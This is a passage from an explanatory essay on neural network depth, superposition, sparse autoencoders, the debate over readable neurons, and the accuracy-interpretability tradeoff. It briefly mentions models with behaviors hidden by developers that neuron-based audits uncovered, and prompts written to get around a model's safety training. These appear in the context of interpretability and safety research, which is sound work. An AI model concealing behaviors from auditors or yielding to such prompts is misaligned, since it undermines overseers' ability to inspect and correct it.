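Gradient descent also limits what depth can achieve. In *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) proved that gradient descent cannot learn Telgarsky's function, although a deep network can represent it exactly. They also showed that, under some technical assumptions, gradient descent on a deep network fails on any function that shallow networks cannot approximate even slightly better than a trivial guess. Depth can still help a lot, because a shallow network that is slightly better than guessing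 may be much worse than a deep one. But the result means that the success of deep learning cannot be explained by functions on which shallow networks do no better than guessing.

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, fitted a formula to the losses of about 200 language models. They found that the part of the loss due to limited depth was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers, so doubling the layers would roughly halve it. They think most layers do similar work and reduce error by averaging out each other's mistakes, rather than each building on the last, as the tents do. In the model they studied most closely, the middle layers changed 99.6% of tokens by small, similar amounts. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that larger models use about the same share of their depth as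 smaller ones, and that models don't use a larger share on harder tasks.

Layers can do similar work and still depend on one another. In *Functional Depth Is Learned*, Kim and Lim (2026) measured the computation that layers produce only together. For two layers, they took the result with both, subtracted the result with each one alone, and added back the unchanged input. The same calculation for the two medicines gives 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, the weight on x₁x₂. Their measure is therefore an interaction between layers instead of between input variables.

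Kim and Lim applied it to groups of two to six neighboring layers in seven language models, and the joint part grew during training in all 35 cases. For six-layer groups in a model with 6.9 billion parameters, it grew from 0.02 to 1.40 times the size of the actual contribution of the group's last layer. Deleting the joint part always harmed the model's predictions more than deleting a random change of the same size. Perhaps each layer makes the same kind of correction, but what it corrects depends on what earlier layers have left. Either way, a researcher who studied one layer at a time would miss part of the computation.

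### A large network can learn a simple function

The number of parameters in a network says little about how complicated its function is. If every weight is zero, a network of any size gives the same answer to everyone. A less trivial case comes from *Depth-Width Trade-offs for ReLU Networks via Sharkovsky's Theorem* (2019), which compares the tent map with a version half as high:

ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − ½)

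This lower tent peaks at ½ and leaves every number up to ½ unchanged, so further copies do not change its output. Ten copies use 20 neurons and produce two straight pieces. The network with 1,024 pieces has the same layers and number of parameters, and differs only in the size of some weights.

Neural networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) studied a network with seven yes/no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 neurons. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, and the network can express almost all of them. But the functions that random weights produced most often were all simple, meaning their tables of 128 answers could be compressed to a short form. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and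 colleagues argue that this bias helps explain why very large networks don't just memorize their training data. They found that the bias toward simple functions exactly offsets the vastly greater number of complex ones.

Functions that are simple in this sense may still be hard to read. A tent function applied ten times in a row has a very short formula, but a reader can't predict its output without doing the calculation. The bias toward simple functions gives researchers reason to hope they can recover the procedure a network has learned, but it doesn't give them a method for recovering it.

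More parameters don't guarantee better predictions either. A larger network has a lower approximation error, but *Mathematical theory of deep learning* shows that the bound on its generalization error, the gap between its performance on the training examples and on new cases, rises at the same time. If that rise outweighs the gain, the network overfits. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) measured a related tradeoff for language models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. From more than 400 training runs, they estimated the loss of a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text as

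loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. A/N^α is the approximation error, the amount by which even a perfectly trained transformer of size N falls short. B/D^β is the error added by training for a limited time on limited text. A, B, α and β are positive constants fitted to the results. With a fixed amount of computing power, a developer who increases N has to reduce D, the amount of training text, so beyond some point a larger model predicts worse.

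Hoffmann and colleagues tested this with a model called Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher, an earlier model trained with the same computing power, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a test with questions from many school and professional subjects, it scored 67.5%, over 7 percentage points more than Gopher. It also outperformed a model with 530 billion parameters.

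## Levels of abstraction inside a deep network

Nobody can tell from a network's size what its neurons respond to. Every weight in Molnar's bicycle model applies to a named input variable, such as temperature, but most weights in a deep network apply to unnamed intermediate variables created during training.

### From edges to objects

Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton described the intermediate variables of image classifiers in *Deep learning*, a 2015 review. The first layer typically detects edges at particular places and angles. The next detects arrangements of edges, a later one combines these into parts of familiar objects, and the layers after that detect whole objects. The researchers called this representation learning, in which a developer supplies raw data and training finds the representations that the task requires.

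A single neuron can detect an edge. Suppose it takes six pixels as input, three in a left-hand column and three in a right-hand column, with brightness from 0 to 1. Its weights are +1 on the left and −1 on the right. If the left column is bright (0.9) and the right one dark (0.2), the sum is 2.7 − 0.6 = 2.1. If all six pixels are equally bright, the sum is 0. If the two brightness values are swapped, the sum is −2.1, which ReLU turns into 0. The neuron therefore responds only to edges whose left side is brighter. A neuron in the next layer can combine several such outputs to detect a corner or a curve.

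These steps raise accuracy because single pixels are a poor guide to what a picture shows. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton used the example of the Samoyed, a white dog that looks like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses and places may have very different pixel values, while photographs of a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose may have nearly the same values. A linear model of the pixels can't group the two Samoyeds together and also separate them from the wolf. Engineers used to write the intermediate steps by hand, which took skill and knowledge of the subject.

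Those engineers knew what they had written. In a trained network, a researcher has to work out what a neuron detects from the pictures that activate it, for example that neuron 310 detects wheels. Someone who receives only the final decision is worse off. A network that scores loans might combine income, the age of a person's accounts and the timing of past payments into a quantity that lenders have no word for. If CK's refusal had depended on such a quantity, she could not have acted on being told that unit 212 was too high.

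### One prediction, several descriptions

Edges, wheels and cars are features at different levels inside a network. Researchers also use "level" to mean one of several descriptions of the same computation. The neuroscientist David Marr set out the standard scheme in *Vision* (1982). The computational level covers what a system computes and why that computation suits its task. The algorithmic level covers the representations the system uses and the steps it takes, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

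Marr's example was a cash register. It adds because addition matches what people expect of a bill, such as that the order of the goods shouldn't change the total. It could add in decimal or binary, with metal wheels or a chip. Someone who studied only the wheels might never realize that the machine was working out a bill. Marr thought that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons was like trying to understand how birds fly by studying only feathers.

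The philosopher Carlos Zednik applied the scheme to machine learning in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2021). Zednik starts from Humphreys's definition of opacity and argues that different people need knowledge at different levels. People affected by a decision mostly need to know what the system computes and why. Developers who want to repair the system need to know how it performs the computation and where in the network this happens.

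For a network that labels a photograph "car", the middle of Marr's three levels of description covers both the learned features and the algorithm.

| Level | Description | Who might need it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The millions of multiplications and additions behind the score | An engineer looking for a corrupted file |
| Learned features | Neurons for wheels and windows were active | A researcher checking that the network doesn't rely on the road |
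| Algorithm | Windows above wheels raise the score for "car" | A developer who wants to predict what happens with an overturned car |
| Goal | The network predicts the label that people would choose, because it learned from their labels | A user deciding what to do with the label |

Chris Olah and colleagues reported roughly this circuit in *Zoom In* (2020), a study of InceptionV1, an image classifier Google built in 2014. They found a car-detecting neuron that responds to windows in the upper part of its receptive field and wheels in the lower part.

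A person can have one of these descriptions without having the next, as with Creel's kinds of transparency. For example, most people know what addition is, but researchers had to trace the computation inside Anthropic's model Claude to find out how it adds. The Court of Justice's objection to formulas is consistent with this distinction between levels, since a formula is a low-level description.

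### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Reading a network's learned features would be fairly easy if each neuron stood for one feature. Anthropic (2022) described an ideal image classifier in which one neuron responds only to the color red and another only to dog snouts. Some real neurons come close, but the company's researchers thought such neurons were rare in large language models.

Many neurons instead seem to respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call them polysemantic. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one in the image classifier ResNet50 that responds strongly to lipstick and wild boars. Another responds to clock faces, combination locks and tall walking birds. (Clocks and combination locks at least both have dials.)

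The most famous polysemantic neuron, in InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers can test whether it responds to something cats and cars share, such as sleekness, by generating many images that activate it strongly and checking them for other sleek things, like snakes and ferrets. According to a forum explainer, *what are polysemantic neurons*, experiments of this kind found only cats and cars.

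One possible cause of polysemantic neurons is the choice of coordinates. Suppose a network stores two learned features in two neurons. It could give each feature its own neuron, or it could store the first as (0.71, 0.71) and the second as (0.71, −0.71), where the numbers are the outputs of the two neurons. In the second case, both neurons respond to both features, but no information is lost because the two directions are at right angles. A later layer that multiplies each output by 0.71 and adds the results gets about 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second.

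*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* adds that nonlinear functions make networks somewhat more likely to line up learned features with their neurons. For instance, ReLU would turn the −0.71 into 0, and the two directions would no longer be at right angles. But this effect doesn't eliminate all polysemantic neurons.

### Three learned features in two dimensions

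The other explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more learned features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* warns against equating superposition with polysemanticity. The example with 0.71 has polysemantic neurons but no superposition, because it stores only two learned features in two neurons.

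The smallest interesting case has three learned features and two dimensions. Their directions can't all be at right angles, but they can be 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores a case by adding up the directions of the active learned features. To read one feature, a later layer multiplies the stored pair of numbers by that feature's direction, number by number, and adds the two products. The same calculation gives the overlap between two directions. For d₁ and d₂ it is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, and the other pairs of directions have the same overlap. So if only the first learned feature is active, the layer gets 1 for it and −0.5 for each of the others. ReLU turns both negative values into 0, which leaves the correct values for all three features.

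| Active | Stored pair | Readings before ReLU | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| First | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two are active, each lowers the other's reading to 0.5. When all three are active, they cancel out, and the stored pair is the same as when none are.

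Whether superposition is useful depends on how often learned features occur together. If each of three features is active in 1% of cases, independently of the others, two or more are active in only about 0.03% of cases, and those are the cases where superposition goes wrong. A network that gave two of the features their own neurons and dropped the third would go wrong in 1% of cases, over 30 times as often. If each feature is active half the time, both arrangements go wrong in half of all cases, so superposition has no advantage. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that toy models from 2022 showed superposition to be an efficient strategy when learned features are rarely active.

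Real networks have far more than two dimensions. A space with hundreds of dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles, so the overlaps can be much smaller than 0.5. But a person who studies one coordinate at a time still may not be able to tell which learned feature is active. In the triangle, the first number in the stored pair is −0.5 whether only the second feature is active or only the third.

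### Sparse autoencoders

If networks do use superposition, researchers need a way to recover the directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the internal activity of the first. It takes a list of numbers x from inside the model, converts it into a much longer list f that consists mostly of zeros, and rebuilds x from f:

rebuilt x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

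loss = (size of x − rebuilt x)² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

Each d is a direction the autoencoder learns, and each f, which can't be negative, is the strength of that direction in the current case. The first part of the loss penalizes bad copies, the second penalizes using many directions at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Given enough stored pairs from the triangle, most with one learned feature active, a sparse autoencoder with three directions could find d₁, d₂ and d₃. The researcher then looks at which inputs make each f large and names it.

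*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of the InceptionV1 image classifier and split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings.

But the autoencoder is only an approximation of the model, so an explanation built on it may have low faithfulness. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when a language model has to continue from the rebuilt numbers instead of its own, the best autoencoders of the time usually reduced its predictions to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. That estimate was for an autoencoder at a single layer, and studying a circuit requires autoencoders at several. Chris Potts of Stanford has mocked the method in verse. According to the notes to the verses, *Methodological disaster zone*, training sparse autoencoders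 is more art than science, and they do worse than simple baselines on a benchmark called AxBench.

A plausible name for a direction also proves little. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point to evidence that sparse autoencoders and other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study that found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.)

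A direction may not even stand for a single concept. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) steered a language model toward four different tasks, including writing in a negative tone, by adding the same direction to its internal activity at different strengths. Hewitt also found two directions that each steered the model toward one task but together steered it toward a third, unrelated one. Hewitt made these directions by optimization, so a critic could call them unnatural, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may really be linear. Still, the results are a reason not to read a strong activation as simply more of the concept that a weak one stands for.

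### The dispute over "already clean" networks

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders because of a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the AI startup Goodfire, helped discover the original examples of superposition and now thinks they were errors.

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review reported that Cammarata now believes the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. If so, the search for sleek animals failed because it tested the wrong shared quality, and the neuron seemed to have two meanings because people have separate words for cats and cars. The new reading should be tested the same way as the old one, by checking whether other V shapes also activate the neuron.

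The evidence from InceptionV1's last layer is more substantial. Researchers had found almost no neurons there that were easy to interpret, which Cammarata blames on problems in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. That share rises to 99% to 100% with improvements that developers have since adopted to help deep layers learn, without changing the network's size or training data. Cammarata also trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader concepts, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. They did not respond to unrelated things more often than neurons in larger versions, as they should have if a shortage of neurons causes such mixing.

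This shows that an image classifier can be readable throughout, and that changes meant to improve learning can also improve readability. It is weaker evidence about the original InceptionV1, whose deep layers are still messy when Cammarata retrains it. Cammarata followed the least readable neurons there and found that they spread to related concepts, but this finding depends on a judgment about which concepts count as related.

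Earlier attempts to explain individual neurons in language models had little success. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2, but only 5,203 of the explanations captured more than half of a neuron's variation. Cammarata audited a newer model, Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs as separate "poles". By this preliminary estimate, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

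These percentages depend on what counts as "one job". A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Another neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this growth recursive generalization and thinks it explains most of the neurons that still look polysemantic. This history makes such a neuron less arbitrary, but a person who hasn't watched it develop will still see it respond to two things with no obvious connection.

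#### Tests of what neurons do

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to which Cammarata contributed, tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In each layer, a router sends every token to a few of many small networks called experts. The chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total. Most of a neuron's influence comes from its rare, strong outputs. When the researchers kept only the 320 neurons with the strongest outputs and set the rest to zero, the loss rose by 2.9%.

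Whether a 2.9% rise in loss is small depends on how much loss training can still remove. Bushnaq had made this point about sparse autoencoders, arguing that the same increase is worse for a model whose loss is already low.

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron, then tested the descriptions. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text is seldom about anything similar, so the description of a Colorado neuron rarely has to distinguish Colorado from Utah. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong outputs, token by token, with outputs predicted from its description. This undid 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, measured against the most that the method could have undone. The descriptions also let a model write text that activated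 neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Random networks could not easily pass such tests by luck, so the results partly answer the dead-salmon objection. Still, the researchers say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, studied how individual neurons affect a model's output. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. It pushes the output toward "John" in both cases, since the tool is called John the Ripper. Judged only by the questions that activate it, the neuron would look like a clear case of a polysemantic neuron.

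They reported three findings:

- In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.
- A neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning if researchers move it to another layer, for most layers. A reader therefore doesn't need a new vocabulary for each one.
- It usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but the neurons involved mostly stand for concepts related to that fact.

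#### More neurons to read in larger models

All of Goodfire's figures on how many neurons can be switched off came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each token if its loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of dense models (those without a router), the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew. In Google's Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needs about twenty times as many active on each token.

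| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

inneratom-ai also noticed that Goodfire had left alone one expert that every token passes through. Counting it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%, although ranking all the neurons together would bring the share needed down to 12%.

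For someone who wants to know everything behind one token, the number of neurons matters more than the share. A person who read one description every ten seconds, day and night, would need 33 days to get through the 286,000 neurons behind a single piece of a word. Narrower questions can involve far fewer neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects.

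#### What the critics dispute

According to *Media Monitor*, Potts told MIT Technology Review that Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because labeling each part doesn't explain how the parts work together. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. According to the summary in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), Nanda's complaint is that the claim stretches the word "readable"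 too far.

Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken the claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. Potts's word "hunch" fairly described much of the essay in October. The experiments published in November answer part of that criticism but not Hilton's.

Other evidence still counts against the idea that each neuron represents a single concept. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* examined several language models and found that even the neurons most strongly tied to one concept consistently responded to others. The strength of the response differed between concepts, with little overlap, so someone interpreting a neuron would need to know how active it was. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used, and whether the descriptions hold up on gibberish or on prompts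 written to get around a model's safety training. Descriptions that work on ordinary text may fail when a model does something unexpected, which is when people most need an explanation.

*I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) suggests how both camps could be partly right. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons of the small networks that process each token (MLPs), because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. The triangle example is consistent with this, since its stored numbers can be negative, as they can in the residual stream but not in the output of a ReLU neuron. If this view is right, researchers may be able to read MLP neurons directly but still need other tools for the residual stream.

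### What readable neurons would give a user

People who run or inspect a model would benefit first. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviors that developers had hidden in a model.

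A person who receives a prediction has no access to the neurons, so someone else would have to look at them and report what they found. Suppose a lender used a network with perfectly readable neurons to refuse CK. The lender could check whether a neuron for "recent missed payment" was active, and CK could object if she had never missed one. That would be worth a lot to her. But thousands of other neurons may have pushed her score up or down a little, and picking a few of them for a letter takes a separate judgment about which ones mattered. The letter would also leave open whether it was fair to count those facts against her. (None of the experiments above involved a credit model, so whether such a network would have neurons this clear is a guess.)

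testingthewaters proposes a simple standard: an explanation should be more informative than just reading the prompt. A user who asks a chatbot about the fourth Gospel learns little from hearing that a neuron for "John" was active. The same fact would be useful if the chatbot had started to talk about password cracking.

Some researchers no longer aim for a complete account at the level of neurons or learned features. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team long tried to break models down into readable components but now prioritizes work that can help with safety soon. For instance, the team wants to find out why a model misbehaved in a particular incident, and to study models "at different levels of abstraction". This is close to Zednik's advice to start with the question someone needs answered.

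### Concepts that people do not have

It is difficult to match a neuron or a direction with a concept that people already know. A network may also rely on concepts that nobody has, and people would then have no name for what a neuron represents, even if it responded to only one concept.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such concepts in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind chess program that became stronger than any human by playing only against itself. They searched its internal activity for directions that distinguish the lines of play it prefers from those it rejects. They kept only concepts that could be taught to a weaker version of AlphaZero, which they tested by training it on example positions and checking whether it then chose the stronger version's moves in new positions. They also compared the concepts with patterns from human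 games and dropped those that human play already covered.

Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles built around the remaining concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set. The study had only four players and no comparison group, so practice may explain some of the gain. Still, the result suggests that people can learn at least part of what a network has learned beyond human knowledge.

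The researchers gave the players only positions and moves, without names or definitions for the concepts. The players could infer the rest because they already knew nearly everything that people know about chess. Few people who receive a prediction know its subject that well.

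## The argument that accuracy must cost interpretability

A neural network can build any intermediate variable that lowers its loss, including ones that people have no name for. A model that people must be able to read is more restricted, so it seems that it must predict worse. The statistician Leo Breiman gave the best-known version of this argument in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001). He criticized other statisticians for assuming that simple formulas had generated their data, often without testing how well those formulas predicted. He preferred methods that treat nature as a black box and aim only to predict its outputs. He thought the drawback was that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors". He called this the Occam dilemma, after the principle that simpler explanations are better.

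Breiman gave single decision trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He had once shown a group of Colorado judges a tree that predicted delays in criminal cases. One of its questions separated District N from the rest, and on the way out he heard one judge tell another that District N had been dragging its feet. A random forest, the method Breiman favored, grows 50 or 100 trees with some randomness in each and lets them vote. He gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability, because following the votes of 100 trees is a huge task. He compared the two methods on ten data sets, including these four:

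| Data set | Test error, single tree | Test error, forest | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 12.4% | 3.4% | 73% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% | 51% |
| Glass | 30.4% | 22.0% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% | 4% |

The random forest was more accurate in every comparison, but only slightly so on the diabetes data. Breiman advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works.

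In 2016, DARPA, the US military's research agency, asked for proposals to make AI explainable. Its call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, described an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability but gave no data. A chart from the program became the standard picture of the tradeoff. It put neural networks at the high-performance end and decision trees at the explainable end, with no numbers on either axis. Gunning and Aha called it a "notional graph" in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, so it did not plot any data. DARPA thought the tension could be reduced, since it was paying researchers to make models more explainable while keeping their performance high.

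In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objected to the chart. She doubted that comparing a tree-building method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 could fairly show that interpretable models are less accurate.

### Four readings of the claim

People who argue about this tradeoff often have different claims in mind:

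- *Every accurate model is opaque.* A single counterexample refutes this. For the two medicines that cancel each other out, the formula x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ gets every patient right, and it fits on one line.
- *The most accurate model is usually opaque.* This is a claim about frequency, so researchers can only test it by comparing models on many data sets.
- *Making a model interpretable always lowers its accuracy.* This would need a proof, or at least a general reason why no readable model can ever match the best opaque one.
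- *Making a model interpretable lowers its accuracy when labor and computing are limited.* This allows that a readable model may be just as good, but adds that someone has to find it.

Breiman wrote "generally" and DARPA wrote "often", so both were describing what usually happens. Rudin calls it a myth that there is "necessarily" a tradeoff, which contradicts neither of them. Her stronger claim, that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well when the input variables already have a meaning, does contradict Breiman.

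### The constraint argument

The best general reason to expect a cost has two premises:

1. The interpretable models that a developer could choose are a subset of all the models that the developer could choose.
2. The best member of a subset cannot be better than the best member of the whole set.

It follows that requiring interpretability cannot raise the best achievable accuracy:

lowest error among all models ≤ lowest error among interpretable models

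Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, formalized this argument without defining interpretability. They assumed only that someone has judged each model to be interpretable or not, and that the judgment does not depend on the training examples. The inequality then holds for any definition of interpretability, because it would hold for any subset of the models, even one chosen by the first letter of their names.

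The argument is valid, but its conclusion is weak because the inequality is "≤" rather than "<", which allows the two errors to be equal. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) accordingly locates the tradeoff in cases where no accurate model is interpretable, and measures it by the accuracy lost when the model must be interpretable.

#### Limited data

The inequality also compares the best models that exist, while a developer has to pick one using limited data. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that a smaller class tends to have a higher approximation error but a lower estimation error, the extra error from learning with limited examples. Suppose that the best model of all has an error of 10% and the best interpretable one has an error of 12%. In standard bounds, the extra error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so 100 times as much data divides it by ten:

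| | All models | Interpretable models |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible error | 10% | 12% |
| Extra error with 1,000 examples | 5% | 1% |
| Total with 1,000 examples | 15% | 13% |
| Extra error with 100,000 examples | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Total with 100,000 examples | 10.5% | 12.1% |

The interpretable model is more accurate than the black-box model with 1,000 examples, but 1.6 percentage points less accurate with 100,000. Two honest researchers could therefore study the same problem with different amounts of data and disagree about whether there is a tradeoff.

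These bounds describe the worst case, and a large class may do much better than its bound. The advantage of a small class also shrinks when the large class can fit the task almost perfectly. The bound on the large class's extra error is then roughly C/m instead of √(C/m), where m is the number of examples and C measures how many different patterns the class can fit. With 100,000 examples, the bound is roughly 0.04 for a rich class with C = 4,000 that can reach near-zero error, and 0.1 for a readable class with C = 1,000 that can't. So restricting the class may not help on tasks with clear right answers, even when data is limited.

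#### Where the line falls

How much accuracy is lost by requiring an interpretable model depends on which models count as interpretable. If only additive models count, the best one for the two medicines has a mean squared error of 0.25. Allowing one term for a pair of variables eliminates this error for the same patients. Because what counts as interpretable depends on the audience, the requirement could reduce accuracy when the model is for a patient but not when it is for a statistician.

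The formal analysis also treats interpretability as a yes-or-no property of a whole model. Dziugaite and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes the view that people should judge interpretability one prediction at a time. By that standard, the tree with 10,000 leaves described earlier could count as interpretable to an applicant.

#### A readable model that is hard to find

Sometimes a perfectly accurate, readable model exists but is very hard to compute. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule with three alternatives, each a list of yes/no conditions. A lender might refuse people who have missed a payment and have high debts, *or* have no income and no savings, *or* opened an account last month and have already overdrawn it. Even if some rule of this form is exactly right, no known algorithm can reliably find one in a reasonable time as the number of variables grows, and under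 a standard assumption in complexity theory, no such algorithm exists.

The problem becomes manageable if the lender accepts a longer rule. Any rule with three alternatives is equivalent to a list of conditions that must all hold, each of the form "A or B or C". With 20 yes/no variables and their opposites, there are 40³, or 64,000, such conditions. An algorithm can start with all of them and cross out each one that some refused applicant in the training data fails to meet. The remaining list may contain hundreds of conditions. The longer rule also takes more examples to learn, since the number needed grows with the cube of the number of variables.

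Both forms can express the same rule, so the best achievable accuracy is identical. Finding the short form takes computing time, which supports the claim about limited budgets but not the claim that interpretability always lowers accuracy. That computing time is also a worst case. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) reports that computers can now find small, accurate decision trees within seconds or minutes, even for large data sets.

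### Rudin's reply to Breiman

Rudin thinks Breiman saw a conflict because he had a narrow idea of simplicity. His simple models were linear models and trees built by CART, a method he helped create in 1984. CART uses rules of thumb to pick one question at a time and never searches for the best whole tree. Breiman's table therefore shows that forests beat CART, but a better tree of the same size might have matched the forests. Linear models are even more limited. Rudin also counts additive models as simple, and these can predict much better and still fit on a sheet of paper.

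Bruce Hoadley, a critic of Breiman who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), had said much of this in 2001. His models performed equally well on test data with anywhere from 27 to 36 input variables, and his scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman answered that Fair Isaac's method was an exception, but Rudin uses another of Breiman's ideas to argue that it is the norm.

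#### The Rashomon set

Very different models often predict about equally well. Breiman named this after Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon* (1950), in which four people give very different accounts of the same crime. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 input variables for a linear model, and many of the resulting models usually come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random weights and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

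Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a class of models F as

{ f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

L(f) is the loss of model f on the training data, f̂ is the model in F with the lowest loss, and θ is a small margin. If f̂ gets 80% of cases right and θ is 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every model in F that gets at least 79% right. The Rashomon ratio is the share of F that belongs to the set.

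Breiman saw these many models as a warning. They differed in which variables they treated as important, so a statistician who read one of them could not assume that it had identified the right ones. Rudin sees them as an opportunity, because if a great many models are good, some of them are probably readable. A large Rashomon set and an Occam dilemma should therefore rarely occur together.

#### Why noise makes the set large

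Noise here means the randomness that makes two borrowers with identical records behave differently. A simple calculation shows one of its effects. If chance reverses a share ρ of the outcomes, a model with error rate e ends up with an error rate of

ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e

With ρ = 0.25, error rates of 10% and 12% become 30% and 31%. The gap shrinks from two percentage points to one, so the worse model enters a Rashomon set with a margin of one point.

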